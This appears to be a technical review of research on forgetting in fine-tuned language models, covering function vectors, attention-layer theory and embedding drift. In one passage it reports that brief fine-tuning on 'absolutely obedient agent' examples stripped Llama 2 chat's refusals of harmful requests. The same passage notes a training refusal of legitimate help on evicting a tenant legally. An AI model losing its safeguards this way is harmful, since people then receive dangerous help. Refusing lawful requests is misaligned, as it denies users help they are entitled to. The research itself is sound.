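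Training a single kind of attention matrix gave the best retention, but the score for new facts was only about 0.005. When training another group of weights taught the model more, the model also forgot more. Growth seems to avoid this trade-off on the four tasks tested with Gemma. Teaching the model many new facts would be a harder test, because judging entailment and translating draw mostly on abilities it already has.

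### An attention model that can be solved exactly

Lee and colleagues study the narrower question of why training a model to answer without examples makes it worse at learning from them, an effect Jiang and colleagues had found. To work with exact formulas, Lee and colleagues use a single attention layer with no perceptron and no softmax, the step that normally turns a head's attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

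The layer does linear regression. Each task is a list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, and the answer to an input $x$, also a list of $d$ numbers, is

$$y = \theta^\top x + e$$

where $e$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Lee and colleagues call $\theta$ a task vector, but it is a set of regression weights that defines the right answers, not a function vector or a task vector in the sense of Hendel and colleagues.

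A few-shot prompt consists of $n$ solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of one task and a new input $x$, and a zero-shot prompt contains only $x$. If $Z$ is the prompt as a matrix, with one column for each of its $N$ items, the layer computes

$$f(Z) = Z + \frac{1}{N}\,V Z Z^\top Q Z$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix, and $Q$ combines the query and key matrices to determine how much each item counts. The prediction is the entry in the last column where the missing answer belongs.

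Pretraining uses many random tasks with solved examples in the prompt. When these prompts are very long, the best weights make the layer predict

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\big(x_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The term in parentheses compares an example's input with the new one, so an example counts for more if the two are alike. With enough examples, the prediction approaches $\theta^\top x$ for any task, which means that the layer has learned to infer the task from the prompt. With no examples there is nothing to sum, and it predicts 0.

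Lee and colleagues then fine-tune this layer to do one target task, $\theta_0$, without examples. They compare the pretrained layer with three ways of fine-tuning it:

- training all the weights on zero-shot prompts
- training only the value matrix on zero-shot prompts
- training only the value matrix on both zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The table shows the mean squared error for $d = 16$, no noise, and a signal $\theta_0^\top\Sigma\theta_0$ of 1. A model that always predicts 0 gets an error of 1 on the target task. The few-shot columns give the limit for infinitely many examples. The opposite task is $-\theta_0$, where every right answer has the opposite sign.

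| Training | Zero-shot, target task | Few-shot, target task | Few-shot, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot prompts | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Value matrix, both kinds of prompts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

With value-only training, the zero-shot error is $2/(d+4)$, or 2/20. The few-shot error is $1/(d+4)^2$, or 1/400, when training uses only zero-shot prompts. When training uses both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, the error on the opposite task is $4/(d+4)^2$, or 4/400.

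### Why training all the weights does the damage

In a zero-shot prompt, the only item the layer can use is the new input. The pretrained $Q$ compares that input with itself and gives it a weight of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. This weight averages 16 here but varies between inputs, and the layer needs a constant weight to answer exactly. Training all the parameters therefore removes the comparison from $Q$, so that every item gets the same weight whatever it contains, and stores the target task in $V$.

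That works perfectly when the prompt has one item. But if 99 examples come first, the new input is one of 100 items, and its correct contribution shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The contributions of the examples average out to roughly zero, because they no longer depend on how closely each example resembles the new input. So adding examples pushes the prediction towards 0, even on the target task.

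Training only the value matrix leaves the comparison in place. The matrix stores a small copy of the target task, $\theta_0/20$. Without examples, the layer predicts

$$\hat y = \theta_0^\top x \cdot \frac{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}{20}$$

which is right only when the varying weight happens to be 20, and this leads to the error of 0.1. With many examples, the layer behaves as if the task were $\theta + \theta_0/20$. It still infers the task from the prompt but adds a twentieth of the target task to it, and the square of 1/20 is 0.0025.

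Training with few-shot prompts can correct this addition only for the target task. It scales the contribution of the examples by 0.95, so that on the target task the two parts add up to $0.95\,\theta_0 + 0.05\,\theta_0 = \theta_0$. On the opposite task they add up to $-0.95\,\theta_0 + 0.05\,\theta_0 = -0.9\,\theta_0$, which is a tenth short of the correct $-\theta_0$ and gives an error of 0.01. For tasks with equally strong signals, this extra error grows as the task becomes less similar to the target.

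These solutions resemble the two accounts of forgetting. After value-only training, the old ability is intact but the new task interferes with it. Subtracting $\theta_0^\top x/20$ from the few-shot prediction would restore the old behavior exactly, much as Jiang and colleagues hoped to do by subtracting the new task's function vector. After training all the weights, subtraction can't help, because training has overwritten the mechanism that inferred the task from the examples. Jiang and colleagues treat failed task inference as a sign of overshadowing, but in this layer it results from that overwriting.

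The model is very different from a real transformer, and "few-shot" has a rather different meaning in it. With 16 dimensions and no noise, the pretrained layer needs 15 examples just to do as well as always predicting 0. The formulas are accurate within these limits. Lee and colleagues trained layers of this kind with 5 dimensions, some noise and 20 examples per prompt, and the errors matched the formulas' predictions. A version with two heads behaved similarly.

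### Value-only training in a language model

Lee and colleagues also tried their remedy on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU with written-out reasoning, using LoRA at rank 128, and chose the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot humanities score. "All" weights here means only the query, key and value matrices, since the perceptrons stayed frozen in every run. These are the accuracies in percent:

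| Matrices trained | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, seven examples | STEM, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Value | 70.2 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Key | 66.4 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| Query | 66.1 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| Value, with few-shot prompts added | 69.6 | 68.4 | 65.3 |

Training only the value matrices improved zero-shot accuracy as much as training all three kinds, and it lowered few-shot accuracy less on these two subjects. Adding few-shot prompts to the training slightly raised few-shot accuracy on humanities but lowered it by 6.5 points on STEM compared with the original model, which also fits the theory. Zero-shot accuracy on STEM fell by more, from 70.7% to 52.3%.

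Other results fit the theory less well. In the theory, examples still help a great deal after value-only training, but in Qwen they raised humanities accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1% before training and lowered it from 70.2% to 67.8% afterwards. The theory also locates the ability to learn from examples in the query and key matrices, so training those should do the most harm. Yet training only the key matrices harmed few-shot accuracy less than training only the value matrices, and even improved it on STEM. The model also learned less of the new task when only the key matrices were trained, so the results may partly reflect the familiar pattern that a model forgets less when it learns less.

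The differences are also small for a test of this size. It has 1,000 questions in four categories. If the categories are equal, each has about 250 questions, and the accuracy in each has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The 1.7-point advantage of value-only training on few-shot humanities questions could easily be chance. The 4.6-point advantage on STEM is better evidence but not conclusive. Lee and colleagues report much smaller errors, at most about 0.5 points, but these reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

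Because Qwen had probably seen similar questions in earlier training, Lee and colleagues also made up a task it was unlikely to know. The model had to choose which of four ranges contained the number of words in an MMLU question. Before training, it got 26.7% right without examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven examples in the prompt, it scored 47.8% after value-only training and 46.6% after full fine-tuning. They describe this result as supportive but not conclusive because the gap is small.

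They didn't measure function vectors in any of these models. The LoRA runs of Jiang and colleagues would be a natural place to measure them, since those runs trained the query and value matrices together. Repeating the runs while training only the value matrices would show whether few-shot accuracy is better preserved in larger models, and whether the function vectors stay closer to the originals when it is.

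## How well function-vector similarity measures an intact ability

Checking whether function vectors stay close to the originals is useful only if closeness indicates what the model can still do. Jiang and colleagues take a stable vector as a sign that prompts still call up the old skill, and a shifted one as a sign that they no longer do. Four recent studies of what these vectors contain give reasons to doubt both interpretations. None measured forgetting, so they bear only indirectly on fine-tuned models.

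High similarity is a partly doubtful sign of an intact ability because vectors with high similarity can still differ substantially. The CommonsenseQA vector in the 2024 experiments had a similarity of 0.95 to the original, but two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector almost a third as long as either of them. Whether the change matters depends on which part of the vector it affects.

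### Heads that push against the right answer

A function vector is a sum whose parts can have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In one task, the rule compared numbers, for example by labeling a pair A if its digits added up to more than 7. In the other, the rule depended on whether the sum of the digits was divisible by a number such as 3.

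For each model and task, Wang picked 20 to 30 candidate heads by their direct contribution to the choice between A and B. The next step was to change the rule behind the examples, keep the question the same, and measure how much of the resulting change in the answer came directly from each head. Over the six combinations of model and task, this gave 54 "writers", which support the right label, and 27 "cancellers", which oppose it. (A head counts twice if it qualifies on both tasks.)

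Wang then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The middle columns show the average change in the log odds of the right label over the wrong one.

| Task and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without either | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
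| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In the first row, removing the cancellers raises the odds of the right label by about a third and removing the writers lowers them by about a fifth, but removing both has no net effect. The cancellation was less exact on five other random samples of prompts, where removing both groups lowered the log odds by 0.05 to 0.07.

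These models can barely do the tasks, since guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The effects on accuracy also depend on the method. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy on the divisibility task rose in all three models. The opposite effects on the log odds are more reliable because they appeared with both methods.

A sum can stay the same while its parts change, which is a problem for research on forgetting. For example, if one head contributes +5 towards the right answer and another contributes −2, the sum is 3. If fine-tuning changes these to +6 and −3, the sum is still 3, so comparing the sums shows no change. But if some kind of question doubles the second head's output, the original model's sum would be 5 − 4 = 1 and the tuned model's would be 6 − 6 = 0.

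So a stable function vector doesn't show that fine-tuning left the individual heads unchanged. It does show that the layers after the last of these heads receive a similar total from them, which is all those layers read of the heads' outputs. In the smaller Llama 2, the ten heads are spread over layers 9 to 16, so the layers in between read a partial sum, in which changes that cancel in the total would be visible. This objection doesn't apply to a 2024 result from Jiang and colleagues. They put the original outputs of the ten heads back into the tuned model, which would have undone any hidden change in them, and accuracy hardly recovered.

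It is unclear how often function vectors in the forgetting studies include cancellers, because Wang didn't select heads in the standard way. The standard ranking keeps the heads with the highest average causal effect, which excludes heads that hinder most tasks but could include a head that helps on most tasks and hinders on one. Wang's results make this plausible. In the smallest model, removing the comparison task's cancellers lowered the right answer's score on antonym prompts by 1.56 (on the log scale), so they had been helping there, though they still slightly hindered the country capitals task.

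### What an average over prompts conceals

The forgetting studies average each head's output over many prompts before comparing them. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead computed a separate function vector for each prompt. They studied six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on ten simple tasks, using 20 to 70 heads per model and 3, 5 or 10 examples per prompt.

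To isolate what one example contributes, they blocked the final token from reading the others. The vector $v$ for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these single-example vectors $v_i$:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

In Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925, even though the weights $w_i$ were the same for a whole batch of prompts.

An example's influence depends on how much attention the heads give it, which depends partly on what the example reveals about the task. In five of the ten tasks, about two-thirds of the examples fit more than one rule. "Let → let" could mean "give the past tense" or "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. In prompts with ten examples from these tasks, three of them unambiguous, those three got 61% of the attention to examples in the intact model, but only 32% when Wang and colleagues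 cut the connections between examples. The model evidently uses the other examples to identify the informative ones.

Averaging function vectors over prompts hides whether the model forms a useful vector every time. Suppose the function vector is (3, 4) on every prompt before fine-tuning, but afterwards it is (6, 8) on half of the prompts and (0, 0) on the other half. The average is still (3, 4), so the similarity is 1, even though the heads no longer signal the task on half of the prompts. Averaging only over prompts that the model answers correctly, as Jiang and colleagues do, could make this worse. If the model fails on exactly the prompts where the signal has disappeared, the average is (6, 8), which also has a similarity of 1 to (3, 4).

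This makes a stable average weaker evidence that task inference is intact. In the formula, $P(\theta \mid x)$ describes what a single prompt $x$ activates, and an average can't show that this has stayed the same for each prompt.

A shift in the average is harder to dismiss. If researchers use the same prompts both times, the average can change only if the vectors for some prompts change. With the filter, though, the two averages may cover different prompts, which could explain some of the shift.

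Vectors for single prompts would be especially useful for studying why fine-tuning damages few-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy. A tuned model might no longer give more weight to the informative examples, or it might still do so but produce the wrong vector. Wang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show which happens.

### Trained vectors work better than extracted ones

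If researchers add an old function vector to a tuned model and its score doesn't recover, they may conclude that the skill is gone. That conclusion assumes that the vector would have worked in a model with the skill intact. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, show how much an extracted vector can miss. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find the vector $v$ that makes the right answers most probable when added to the activity at the last token. In other words, they minimized

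$$-\log P_{M+v}(y \mid x)$$

over labeled examples, where $M+v$ is the model with the vector added.

The tests covered seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and movie-review sentiment. With a trained vector added at its middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83.49% without examples in the prompt. It averaged 37.30% with the ordinary function vector, and just under 80% with eight examples and no vector. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary vector, because extracted vectors usually work best about a third of the way up the model. But the trained vectors also did better at every other layer, and in four other Llama models.

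If adding a function vector fails to restore an ability fully, that is therefore only weak evidence that tuning overwrote the ability. In the 2024 experiments, adding a function vector brought the original Llama 2 to 68% on CommonsenseQA and the tuned model to 49%. If the conditions were the same, the difference looks like damage to the later layers. It could also mean that the tuned model responds less well to an extracted vector and would catch up if given a trained vector. The same caution applies whenever both models get the old vector and the tuned one still does worse.

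Trained vectors have the opposite problem, because they could teach the model a skill and not just recall one it already has. They learn from labeled examples (up to 240 for antonyms), and Yang and colleagues present them as a lightweight form of fine-tuning. On movie-review sentiment, a single trained vector reached 92.89%, versus 91.63% for a small LoRA adapter with twice as many trainable parameters.

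Tasks made up of separate facts can avoid this problem. Someone could train a vector for capitals on one set of countries and test it on others. The training examples don't include the test countries' capitals, so a tuned model that names them correctly must have kept those facts. This doesn't work as well for tasks with a general rule, because training might have encoded the rule in the vector.

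Experiments with trained vectors give another reason why a low similarity alone doesn't establish that a model has forgotten something. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors separately for each task. Vectors for the same task were more alike than vectors for different tasks, but in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B they were only moderately alike. Several different directions can apparently bring out the same ability, so a function vector could change direction somewhat during fine-tuning without any loss of skill. The correlation that Jiang and colleagues found between similarity and test scores may still hold.

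### Recognizing the kind of answer and finding the right one

Yang and colleagues took a trained vector for one entailment test, with the answers "true" and "false", and tried it on the other tasks. Accuracy was 46.21% on a second entailment test with the same answers and at most 1.30% on everything else. Guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50% on the second test, so the vector seems to have transferred little more than the set of possible answers.

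Three of the same researchers, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), find in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that separate attention heads handle the two parts of such a task. Recognition heads promote all the possible answers, and learning heads favor the right one among them.

Every token has an output direction $u_y$, and a head whose output $a$ points that way makes the token more likely. Let $Pa$ be the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the directions of the possible answers. The two scores are

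$$\text{recognition} = \|Pa\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a \cdot (u_{y} - u_{y'})}{\|Pa\|}$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. Say that "positive" has the direction (1, 0), "negative" has (0, 1), and the right answer is "positive". A head with the output (3, 3) promotes both equally and scores 4.24 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head with the output (1, −1) scores 1.41 on both.

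The tests covered seven classification tasks with eight examples per prompt, mainly in Llama 3 8B but also in five other models. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads (about 30 of 1,024) reduced the share of answers that came from the right set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but accuracy by about 30%. When the labels in the examples were swapped, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive", removing the learning heads raised accuracy, presumably because these heads had been passing on the false mapping.

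Yang and colleagues tested which heads make better task vectors by summing each group's outputs and adding the result to prompts without examples. On classification, the recognition heads' vector restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, and the learning heads' vector raised it less. In the two Qwen models, which were already fairly accurate without examples, the two vectors worked about equally well. The learning heads' vector worked better for writing short movie reviews with a given sentiment.

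It isn't clear which of the two an ordinary function vector captures. Yang and colleagues lean towards recognition. They found that recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, and they cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. But Yin and Steinhardt found little or no overlap between the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads, although heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated.

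The standard extraction method tests attention heads on prompts with shuffled answers, which already show the model what kind of answer to give. Function vectors still more than doubled GPT-J's accuracy on such prompts, so on simple word tasks they most likely convey the mapping from input to answer, as well as helping the model recognize the task.

In the multiple-choice tests used in the forgetting studies, the right letter changes from question to question, so a function vector averaged over many questions can't contain it. The prompts mostly share the format and a general instruction to pick the best option. Researchers also keep one set of heads with large effects across many tasks. This may favor recognition heads, since Yang and colleagues found that recognition heads are much the same from task to task while learning heads vary.

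A high cosine similarity may show mainly that the model still represents the kind of answer. Suppose a function vector is (3, 1), where the first number stands for the kind of answer and the second for the mapping. If fine-tuning changes it to (3, 0), the mapping is gone, but the similarity is still 0.95.

Overshadowing could still be the explanation. A tuned model that no longer gives the right kind of answer may well still have the underlying skill, and Yang and colleagues attribute poor zero-shot accuracy mainly to weak recognition. Their results count only against the claim that a stable vector shows the whole skill is intact.

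### Injection doesn't depend on similarity

Jiang and colleagues have a good reply to these objections because they also changed the model's activity directly. Injecting a vector tests what the later layers can do with it, whatever it contains and however its parts combine. If a tuned model starts naming capitals again after an injection, it must have kept both the facts and the layers that retrieve them. Opposing heads, averages that hide variation and a weak extraction method could all make the test fail, but they can't easily make it succeed.

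An injected vector can raise a score just by getting the model to give the right kind of answer again, but that can't explain why the tuned Llama 2 recovered to well above chance on CommonsenseQA. The four studies therefore don't refute the claim that this model kept some ability it no longer showed.

They do undermine using similarity as a substitute for injection. This matters because the injection tests cover only the smaller Llama 2, and the wider claim about several models relies on similarity.

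### Controls for a sound study

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by extracting vectors from single prompts and by counting separately how many answers have the right form and how many of those are correct. They would also need four controls:

- Re-selecting the heads after fine-tuning, and reporting the similarity for both the old and the new set, since either one alone can mislead.
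- Repeating every measurement with random heads from the same layers. For injection, the vector from these heads should be as long as the real one, so that any difference comes from its direction.
- Using several random seeds, both for fine-tuning and for choosing the prompts. Two vectors extracted from the original model on different prompts show how much similarity to expect when nothing has changed. If that figure is 0.96, a similarity of 0.95 after fine-tuning means very little.
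- Injecting the vectors into the model before fine-tuning as well as after it, with the layer and strength chosen on separate questions. It would be best to try both models' vectors in both models. If the two vectors work equally well in each model but the tuned model still lags behind, the gap comes from how its later layers respond. A trained vector could help to show whether they have lost the skill or just need a different signal.

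## Tests of forgetting that do not use function vectors

If tuned models often keep skills that they no longer show, researchers should be able to find those skills by other methods too. They can train a model briefly on material that can't teach it the missing answers, then check whether the answers come back. In a well-controlled experiment on invented facts, nearly all the missing answers came back. Other researchers have found forgetting that is easy to reduce during training but very hard to repair afterwards, which fits overshadowing less well.

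### Recovering old facts by training on different ones

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, divide what a model needs for a task into underlying knowledge, which is what it has stored, and task alignment, which is its ability to apply that knowledge to a given kind of prompt. They call forgetting spurious when the model loses the alignment but keeps the knowledge. They write performance as the sum of the two, which can't be literally right, since a model with perfect knowledge and no alignment would answer nothing correctly. Jiang and colleagues' formula, which multiplies task inference by task execution, is closer to what Zheng, Cai and colleagues describe.

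The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, because it is hard to tell what an ordinary language model knew before fine-tuning. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on questions about 50,000 of these people ("What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?"), which taught it to answer questions but gave it no new facts. They then fine-tuned it on the same kind of questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered, so it had to learn the facts as well.

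Within the first 150 of the 62,500 steps in this last stage, accuracy on questions about the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took versions of the model from throughout training, trained each for a single pass on the questions about half of these people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy there recovered to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final version.

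One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so the model must have kept the facts about the people in the test. The design is like training a vector for capitals on some countries and testing it on others, but with fine-tuning instead of a vector. The recovery used a lot of data, about 150,000 questions. That doesn't weaken the conclusion, but we don't know how few questions would have been enough.

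Unstable training doesn't explain the drop, because lower learning rates only delayed it from about step 200 to step 1,000. The number of new facts did matter, since the model forgot little when each task covered only 20 or 200 people.

### Evidence from chat models

Zheng and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which refused every harmful request in their test. They trained it for ten steps on ten harmless examples in which it plays an "absolutely obedient agent", after which it complied with 99.80% of the harmful requests. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model had written, and compliance fell to 0.77%.

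This is weaker evidence than the biographies provide, because refusing is easy to learn. Ten refusals might teach even a base model that never had safety training to refuse, and the paper doesn't report testing this. The measure also doesn't distinguish restored judgment from a habit of refusing everything. Such a habit is a real possibility, because one of the ten training examples is a refusal to explain how to legally evict a tenant.

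They also trained Llama 3 8B on the TRACE tasks. Its score for classifying central bank statements was 71.25 right after training on that task, 0 after training on science questions, and 62.41 after the next task, arithmetic. The score of 0 is far below chance, which again suggests that the answers were in the wrong form. But the science score fell from 59.34 to 24.50 after the arithmetic task and ended at 23.92. The model may have lost knowledge, or its answers may have had a format problem that none of the later tasks fixed.

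*SEFE* tries to separate forgetting the answer format from forgetting knowledge, in a model that takes images as well as text. After LoRA training on eight tasks in a row, the model scored an average of 28.62 points lower on them than it had just after learning each one. Some of its answers were in the wrong format, such as box coordinates for a multiple-choice question. Rewriting a fifth of the training data into four other answer styles reduced the drop to 20.26 points. Adding a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks reduced it further, to 10.45.

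So at least part of the loss came from answer style. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2's instruction probability fell while its knowledge probability did not. But the 8.36 points recovered in the first step don't measure the effect of answer style alone, because mixing styles also makes the tasks more alike, which may protect knowledge too.

### Why freezing the lowest layers helps

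To find out what the first 150 steps do, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which each stage of training changed the weights. An angle near 0 degrees between two updates means they changed a weight matrix along the same directions, and an angle near 90 degrees means the directions were unrelated.

The first 150 training steps on the new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had. The same changes improved answers about the new people and worsened answers about the old ones, so these steps seem to undo the old alignment. The later steps changed the lowest layers, including the input embeddings, along very different directions. The model apparently learned to answer questions again, but in a way that didn't work for the facts it already had.

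A short calculation shows how old knowledge could survive such an update. Suppose that a layer computes $Y = WX$ and that training adds a change $\Delta W$ at right angles to the existing weights, so that $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. The output then shifts by $\Delta W X$, and

$$Y^\top(\Delta W X) = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0$$

The shift is orthogonal to everything the layer produced before, so it adds to the old output without erasing it. Later layers may still process the sum incorrectly, and shifts from several layers accumulate. The full proof covers only linear layers without attention, and the updates were nearly orthogonal mainly in the lowest layers. The proof shows that knowledge can survive a shift, but not that it did in this model.

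The obvious remedy is to freeze the lowest layers and the input embeddings. These are the accuracies after training on the new people:

| Method | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the lowest 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
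| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing was the best method that needed no old data. It kept less than half of the facts accessible, even though the unprotected model still stored about 96% of them. Subtracting part of the weight change, which resembles subtracting a new task's function vector, also helped only a little.

The results on real models are mixed. Freezing three layers of Llama 3 raised its average TRACE score from 47.38 to 53.20, though its final science score was 23.92 with or without freezing. Freezing six layers of Llama 2 cut compliance after the obedient-agent training from 99.80% to 1.15%, but perhaps only because the model learned less of the new persona in ten steps. When Llama 3 learned ten batches of 1,000 facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised its final accuracy from 62.47% to 70.88%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered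 it to 51.49%.

### Damage to the output embeddings

*A Deafening Silence* locates much of the forgetting at the other end of the model. The output embeddings are a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores token $t$ by multiplying its row $w_t$ by the final residual stream $h$. If $p_t$ is the probability of the token and $y$ is the right one, the gradient for that row is

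$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t = y]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Each training step moves the right token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from it. If a token never appears in the new data, its row only ever moves away.

These pushes are tiny, but the Adam optimizer enlarges them. It changes a weight by roughly

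$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the average of recent gradients, $\sqrt{v}$ their typical size, and $\epsilon$ a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$. Suppose that a weight's gradient is always $10^{-7}$. Then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both $10^{-7}$, and the step is 0.91 times the learning rate, almost as large as for a weight whose gradient is always 0.001. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-4}$, the first weight's step shrinks to a thousandth of the learning rate, while the second weight still takes a step of 0.91.

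The paper's remedy is therefore to raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. The main experiments trained eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English text and code. The higher $\epsilon$ removed 39.4 to 67.9% of this forgetting in seven models, generally without making them learn less Korean. Training was unstable in the eighth, which was the smallest. For example, the probability that Qwen2.5 0.5B gave the correct next token fell to about 53% of its former value, on a geometric average, with the usual $\epsilon$ and to 82% with the higher one.

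Freezing experiments support this location. In five of the models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31.3 to 51.0%. Freezing an equal number of low-gradient weights in the attention heads and perceptrons reduced it by 0.4 to 12.3%.

### Why failed repairs matter

The rows of absent tokens drift largely in one shared direction during training. Subtracting that drift afterwards recovered at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in the three models tested, and subtracting all of the drift made the models worse at Korean. In separate runs that mixed 1% of old text into training, fully restoring the original rows increased forgetting by 12.3% to 68.7%, with larger increases the longer the model had trained.

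This is a problem for a simple version of overshadowing, in which the old skill lies intact beneath a new pattern and removing the pattern should bring it back. The paper's explanation is that the rows also learned to compensate for the drift. Removing the shared drift hardly changed forgetting, while removing everything else that had changed in those rows multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4. An edit that removes both changes puts the old rows back into a model that has since adapted to different ones.

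The failure of these edits shows that part of the forgetting is hard to reverse by editing, but not that it is permanent. Zheng and colleagues' attempt to undo forgetting by subtracting weight changes also did poorly, yet further training recovered almost all of the facts. An equivalent test here would train the output embeddings briefly on some old text and measure the loss on other old text.

Most of these experiments also continued pretraining on new text, which is quite different from instruction tuning. When three of the models were trained on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, the higher constant removed only 5.6 to 14.6% of the forgetting, while freezing the perceptrons removed 27.9 to 44.8%. On KoAlpaca, the Korean counterpart, the higher constant removed 29.8 to 43.3%. So the benefit of the higher constant seems to depend more on whether the data contains new vocabulary than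 on whether it consists of instructions.

Jiang and colleagues' 2025 experiments couldn't have shown this kind of damage, because they left the output embeddings fixed. In Qwen, training the output embeddings along with the LoRA additions increased forgetting 23-fold.

### Two ways to lose a feature

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a more precise way to describe what has failed. They treat a layer's activity as a sum of features:

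$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the input $x$. Later layers recover $f_i(x)$ by multiplying the activity by a readout vector $r_i$.

Training can reduce a feature's share of the layer's capacity, which they define as

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

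If a layer represents two features as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a capacity of 1 because they don't overlap. If the first rotates to (0.6, 0.8), its capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61, and later layers can't separate the two as cleanly. If it also shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.28, and later layers can't make up for such a loss.

Alternatively, the features may keep their full capacity while later layers fail to read them correctly. If both features rotate by 90 degrees, they still don't overlap, but each old readout now detects the other feature. Adjusting the readouts fixes this completely.

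Masip and colleagues tested whether forgetting happens because features fade or because they move, using a small vision transformer that learned five image-classification tasks in turn. They located the most important features for each old task in the final model and built a new classifier that read them in their current positions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others, so most of the loss probably came from fading. They consider the result preliminary because the experiment was small and the method for finding features is approximate.

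The biographies are the clearest case of a model failing to access facts it still retains. If it had lost the capacity to represent the old facts, it couldn't have recovered 96% of them from questions about other people. The style errors in SEFE look similar, but the rest of the forgetting it reports could be either failed access or lost capacity.

The rows of the output embeddings are readouts, so the damage in *A Deafening Silence* is also at least partly a readout failure. By Masip and colleagues' definition, realigning the rows should repair it unless the model has also lost capacity. The failed repairs don't contradict this, because restoring old rows isn't the same as realigning them if the features they read out have moved.

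Overshadowing of a function vector differs slightly from both. In this formula's terms, the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 suggest that $f_i(x)$ had fallen while $\phi_i$ and $r_i$ still worked, which is why injection could help. The way earlier layers process the instruction must have changed, and the cause could be a loss of capacity or a failure of reading in those layers.

### When each account holds

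Whether old knowledge stays intact depends partly on what the new data contains. Palit and colleagues, who saw forgotten facts return without any training on them, explain this with a small model in which every fact has a key:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part $\mu$, and $e_i$ is specific to one fact. Because of the shared part, learning new facts also moves each old fact's internal state by about $-\alpha\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the error signals are similar and the old states move together.

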